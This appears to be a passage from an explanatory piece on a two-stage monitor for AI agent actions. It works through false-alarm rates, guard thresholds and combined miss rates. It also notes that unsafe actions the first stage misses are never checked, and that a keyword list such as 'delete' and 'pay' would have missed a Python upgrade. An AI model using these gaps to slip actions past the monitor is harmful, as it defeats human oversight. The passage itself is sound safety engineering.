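The second row is optimistic because it keeps the false alarm rate at 4.5 per cent. Scrolling and opening menus are easy to recognise as safe, but a purchase the user requested can look much like one the user didn't. The 20 per cent rate in the third row is probably more realistic, and it still produces far fewer false alarms than checking every action.

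With fewer false alarms, the guard could use a stricter threshold to catch more unsafe actions. If that threshold detected 95 per cent of unsafe actions and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the other selected actions, the guard would raise 18 false alarms, still fewer than half as many as before.

The first stage can pass some safe actions to the guard, but it must not miss unsafe ones, because nothing checks them afterwards. A list of words such as "delete" and "pay" would have missed the Python upgrade. Engineers therefore have to measure the first stage's misses separately. If it misses 2 per cent of unsafe actions and they calibrate the guard to miss at most 1 per cent of those it receives, the two stages together can miss nearly 3 per cent.
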